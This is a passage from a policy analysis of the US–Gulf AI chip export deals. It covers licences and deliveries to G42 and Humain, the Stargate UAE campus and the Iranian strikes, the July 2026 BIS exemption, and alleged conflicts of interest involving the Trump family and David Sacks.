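The deals would be open to objection by the hawks' measure even if no Chinese company ever used a Gulf data centre. Mowshowitz accepted that unpublished terms might justify the deals, but only if the United States kept control of the computing power, could not have got better terms, and could not have used the chips itself.

The last condition matters because the supply of advanced chips was limited. If American companies would have bought and installed every chip, each one sent to Abu Dhabi meant one fewer in the United States. The deals would increase the total number installed only if those companies were short of money or electricity. Mowshowitz doubted that they were short of money, since the largest were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that defended the deals,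 was more worried about financing. If Mowshowitz was right, the Gulf's matching investment in American data centres, which Sacks called a "huge win", would mostly compete for the same chips.

Electricity is a better argument for building in the Gulf. Sacks said on the podcast that the administration was making it easier to permit and build power plants. His co-hosts were less confident later in the episode. Friedberg said the United States had about one terawatt of generating capacity and was heading for two, while China had three and was heading for eight. Palihapitiya complained that the budget bill the House had just passed would leave less electricity for AI.

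Mowshowitz agreed that the Gulf's electricity was valuable but thought the American shortage was a policy choice, since Washington could have fixed it by overriding its own permitting rules. The whole Abu Dhabi campus would use about 1% as much electricity as the United States generates on average, but this comparison understates the difficulty, because a data centre needs its power in one place and new grid connections can take years.

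How much this matters depends on the number of chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands over two or three years a manageable risk. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course for data centres on the scale of the leading AI labs, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could build the world's largest training cluster. They counted each Nvidia GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100s. On that basis, the 100,000 chips a year reported for G42 would equal 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years, which is above the 400,000 threshold. The 35,000 approved later equal about 87,500, well below it.

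Housing chips far from the United States also exposes them to military attack. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

### What Washington could have asked for

Schneider thought the administration had asked for too little in return for the chips. He believed the Gulf's real alternative was to have no chips at all, so Washington could have charged three times the market price or insisted that American cloud companies hold an off switch. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and said Washington could also demand an end to joint military exercises with China. They expected American bargaining power to peak in 2025.

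The terms Sacks promoted were mostly about investment, and the totals are hard to believe. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. Mowshowitz pointed out that its existing direct investment in the United States was $38 billion and that its sovereign wealth funds held about $1.9 trillion.

Sacks could answer that lock-in gives Washington bargaining power, but this is true only if Washington is prepared to refuse replacement chips. Just Security concluded that the July 2026 exemption had given most of this power away, and that the UAE had apparently made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. The host country also has some bargaining power because it can cut off the electricity.

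### Advanced AI under authoritarian governments

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that even tens of thousands of chips would be enough to model nuclear weapons or do sophisticated intelligence analysis. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supposed he would make the deals if he were president. But he wondered who would have final control of the data centres, and had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here", including his own.

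Calacanis brought up human rights on All-In. He guessed that concerns about them had held back some Biden officials, and said that rights and individual freedoms were growing quickly in the region, so the United States should encourage this by working with governments there. He gave no examples. Sacks agreed, and praised the part of Trump's Riyadh speech that criticised "neocons" and interventionists for lecturing the Middle East.

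Their answer was about whether Americans should tell the Gulf states how to run their societies, but the critics were asking what those governments could do with the chips, such as searching phone records and camera footage for dissidents. Sacks could have given a better reply by citing the 80% term, since an American company that operates the machines can turn a customer away. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that American companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do with the chips. G42 would also run its own 20%.

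## Did the deals deliver what was promised?

By December 2026, the Gulf had received far fewer American chips than the May 2025 announcements had suggested. But the UAE government and G42 could now buy advanced chips without a licence, a benefit the announcements had not mentioned.

### Licences and deliveries

The Commerce Department granted the first licences in October 2025, five months after Trump's trip. The licences went to American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The size of these sales is unclear. Semafor and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* both relied on Bloomberg's reporting, but Semafor put the sales at billions of dollars and Tom's Hardware at tens of billions.

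G42 and Humain got their approvals on 19 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not specify these requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them, so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could invest with more certainty, and to set a timetable for delivering chips after approval.

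For G42, 35,000 chips was about a third of what it had reportedly expected each year. For Humain, it was about 6% of the 600,000 chips it had said earlier the same day that it would buy (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

Humain had some of its chips by December 2025. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery to his country on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the deals. The UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026) quotes him as saying more were on the way, but he gave no number.

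Washington got some of the verification Sacks had promised. G42 built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules for its data centres. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department under-secretary, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture" (The National, 2026). This would let American officials check for improper use of its clusters, which goes much further than counting racks. But the State Department was more cautious after meeting Emirati officials in March, saying that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

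### The Abu Dhabi campus

OpenAI had promised the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to The National (2025). The builders appear to have missed the third-quarter target. In late October 2026 G42 still expected to open the first phase that year but had given no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

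Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data centre directory, showed no running capacity on 18 November and projected 200 megawatts for December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the projection was based partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late. Epoch expects the full gigawatt around January 2028.

The original promise could therefore still be kept, but only barely. The 200 megawatts is only 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use about half of those 200 megawatts.

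### The war with Iran

Nobody on All-In mentioned the danger of a military attack when the hosts discussed the Gulf deals in May 2025, although Houthi drones and missiles had killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The following month, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of where they believed it was. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

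Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people familiar with the project who said the UAE was rethinking it. Four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, mountain sites for military data, and drone and missile interceptors. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

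Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to count racks at each site, some perhaps inside mountains.

The war also weakened the commercial case. Before it, developers in the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with 24 months in the United States, according to a cost model that Just Security describes. A six-month delay would more than erase that lead. If building costs other than computing equipment also rose by 10%, and war insurance cost 0.5% of the investment each year, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. For Stargate UAE, which Reuters says will cost $30 billion, insurance at that rate would cost $150 million a year.

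These are the model's assumptions, and real delays could be shorter or longer. The Gulf still has cheap energy and governments eager to build. But Sacks presented the Gulf data centres as an addition to American capacity, and a data centre that Iran can disable for months adds less capacity than its size suggests.

### American ownership and matching investment

Sacks had said that American companies would own and operate at least 80% of the chips. Official texts support this only loosely. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", but gives no percentage. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres. According to The National, he also wrote on X that the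 government would authorise only data centres working with operators it had approved. These statements cover who runs the chips, but not who owns them. The 80/20 split comes from Sacks and press reports, and the BIS rule of July 2026 sets no ownership share or quota.

The difference matters at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips there, although G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Stargate UAE is one gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus, so G42 could own every chip in it and still leave American companies with 80% of the finished campus. But that depends on the other four gigawatts, which are further off and which the UAE is now replanning. Until American companies install their own chips there, most chips on the campus could be Emirati-owned.

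The promised matching investment in the United States is even harder to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists Emirati investment in OpenAI's American Stargate data centres as part of the deal. When G42 got its chip approval in November 2025, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would keep matching in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. One visible project is in New York State, where G42's subsidiary Core42 announced an expansion in June 2026, according to its *Press Releases*.

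Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion and the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. If the UAE's promise of matching investment covers every dollar spent there, it should be putting similar sums into American AI infrastructure, but it would owe less if only Emirati spending counts and American companies pay for some of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the UAE "reaffirmed" the promise, but gives no investment figures for either country.

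The larger totals don't show whether the deals delivered what was promised. Otaiba spoke of "a trillion dollars already invested", and BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, far above Mowshowitz's figure from a year earlier. The trillion-dollar figure probably includes shares and other holdings that statisticians don't count as direct investment. Much of the investment has nothing to do with AI, and some must predate the deals.

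Some evidence suggests that Washington tried to enforce the UAE's investment pledges. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill them. After July 2026, the department had fewer sales it could withhold.

### The exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from the missile-technology group that had subjected it to chip licensing since 2023 to a group made up mostly of close allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of its new group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. The change also eased exports of military equipment, satellites and drone technology.

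BIS treated advanced AI chips separately. It kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval to join the list. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned against headlines that suggested broad new access. BIS expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, though a single approval had covered 35,000 chips. BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

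If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April, they can apply to stay on the list. (That date is from the Federal Register notice; Skadden's summary incorrectly gives 10 April.) The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The notice gives the Defense Department no role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system left no room for debate within the administration, where disagreements had slowed earlier licences.

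BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, support for the war against Iran, investment in the United States and export controls. The war had helped the UAE get its chips, although it had also made the campus riskier. BIS also said that its officer in the UAE worked with local authorities to prevent diversion. These are mostly reasons for rewarding an ally, and BIS did not mention Sacks's argument about Huawei.

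Just Security had criticised the loss of the licence conditions on Chinese remote access. The loss probably had little practical effect in the first few months, because Stargate UAE was not yet running and BIS introduced its worldwide remote-access rule in November.

### Who will own G42?

Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42. In September 2026, its executives were in exploratory talks about either bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relied on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. G42 had made no final decision and said it did not comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, so Washington is asking for American control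 in addition to American investment.

A sale could satisfy Sacks's 80% term without moving any chips, because G42's share would become American too. It might also loosen the limits on Chinese customers, because G42 might qualify for the remote-access rule's exemption for American companies if it moved its headquarters. How much a sale would matter depends on who runs G42 afterward. Its chairman is now Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

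### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, and Humain still needs a licence for advanced chips. Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expected both countries to ask for the same treatment.

Humain may have difficulties besides licensing. Its executives gave few details of their building plans on a Saudi podcast in May 2026, and Just Security reported signs that demand for the most advanced chips was weakening in the region. In October Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. That is more than the 18,000 chips in Humain's original first phase but fewer than the 35,000 it already had permission to buy.

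Huang stepped down at Nvidia in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts, pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer big deals.

### The Trump family's business with the UAE

Critics have also asked whether the UAE paid for its access. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Sheikh Tahnoon then became involved through two deals.

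| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | A company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon buys 49% of World Liberty for about $500 million |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon controls, will use its stablecoin to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
| 13–15 May 2025 | BIS drops the Diffusion Rule, and the two governments announce the Abu Dhabi campus |
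| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% purchase |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS exempts G42 from licensing and promises MGX a favourable review |

The January purchase reportedly brought Trump family companies at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, published in June 2026. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

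The second deal was valuable because a stablecoin issuer sells digital tokens for a dollar each, promises to buy them back at that price, and keeps the interest on the dollars in the meantime. Bloomberg calculated that $2 billion would earn $80 million a year at 4%, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

The Democrats list ten decisions that helped the UAE, including an arms sale and the pardon of Binance's founder, and say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the chip exemption a "corrupt deal" and wanted Lutnick and Kessler to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

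Helberg had rejected the accusation at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export AI chips. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, found no evidence in the July rule that the World Liberty deals had influenced it.

The payments came before the decisions, but the dates don't show that one caused the other. Some evidence weighs against a simple exchange. G42 waited ten months after the January purchase for its first approval, American companies got their licences before it did, and Humain received the same number of chips on the same day without being part of either deal. The July rule looks worse because it favours the UAE over Saudi Arabia and singles out MGX for help, though the war could also explain at least the preference for the UAE. Even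 without proof of a bargain, the president had a conflict of interest, because his family had received money from a foreign official whose company needed the administration's permission to buy chips.

Sacks's finances have also drawn questions. Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin named him and Witkoff when they called for an investigation into whether officials were profiting from foreign cryptocurrency deals. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that All-In had asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for the July 2025 event where Trump presented his AI plan. Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. Holdings like these would mean he benefits financially when American AI companies do well in general, which is a less serious charge than being paid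 for a particular deal.

David Sacks was still the White House adviser in January 2026, when he appeared with Peng Xiao at Davos to discuss the partnership, according to G42 (2026). He left that post in March after using up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, and moved to co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. BIS issued the July exemption after he had left the adviser post.
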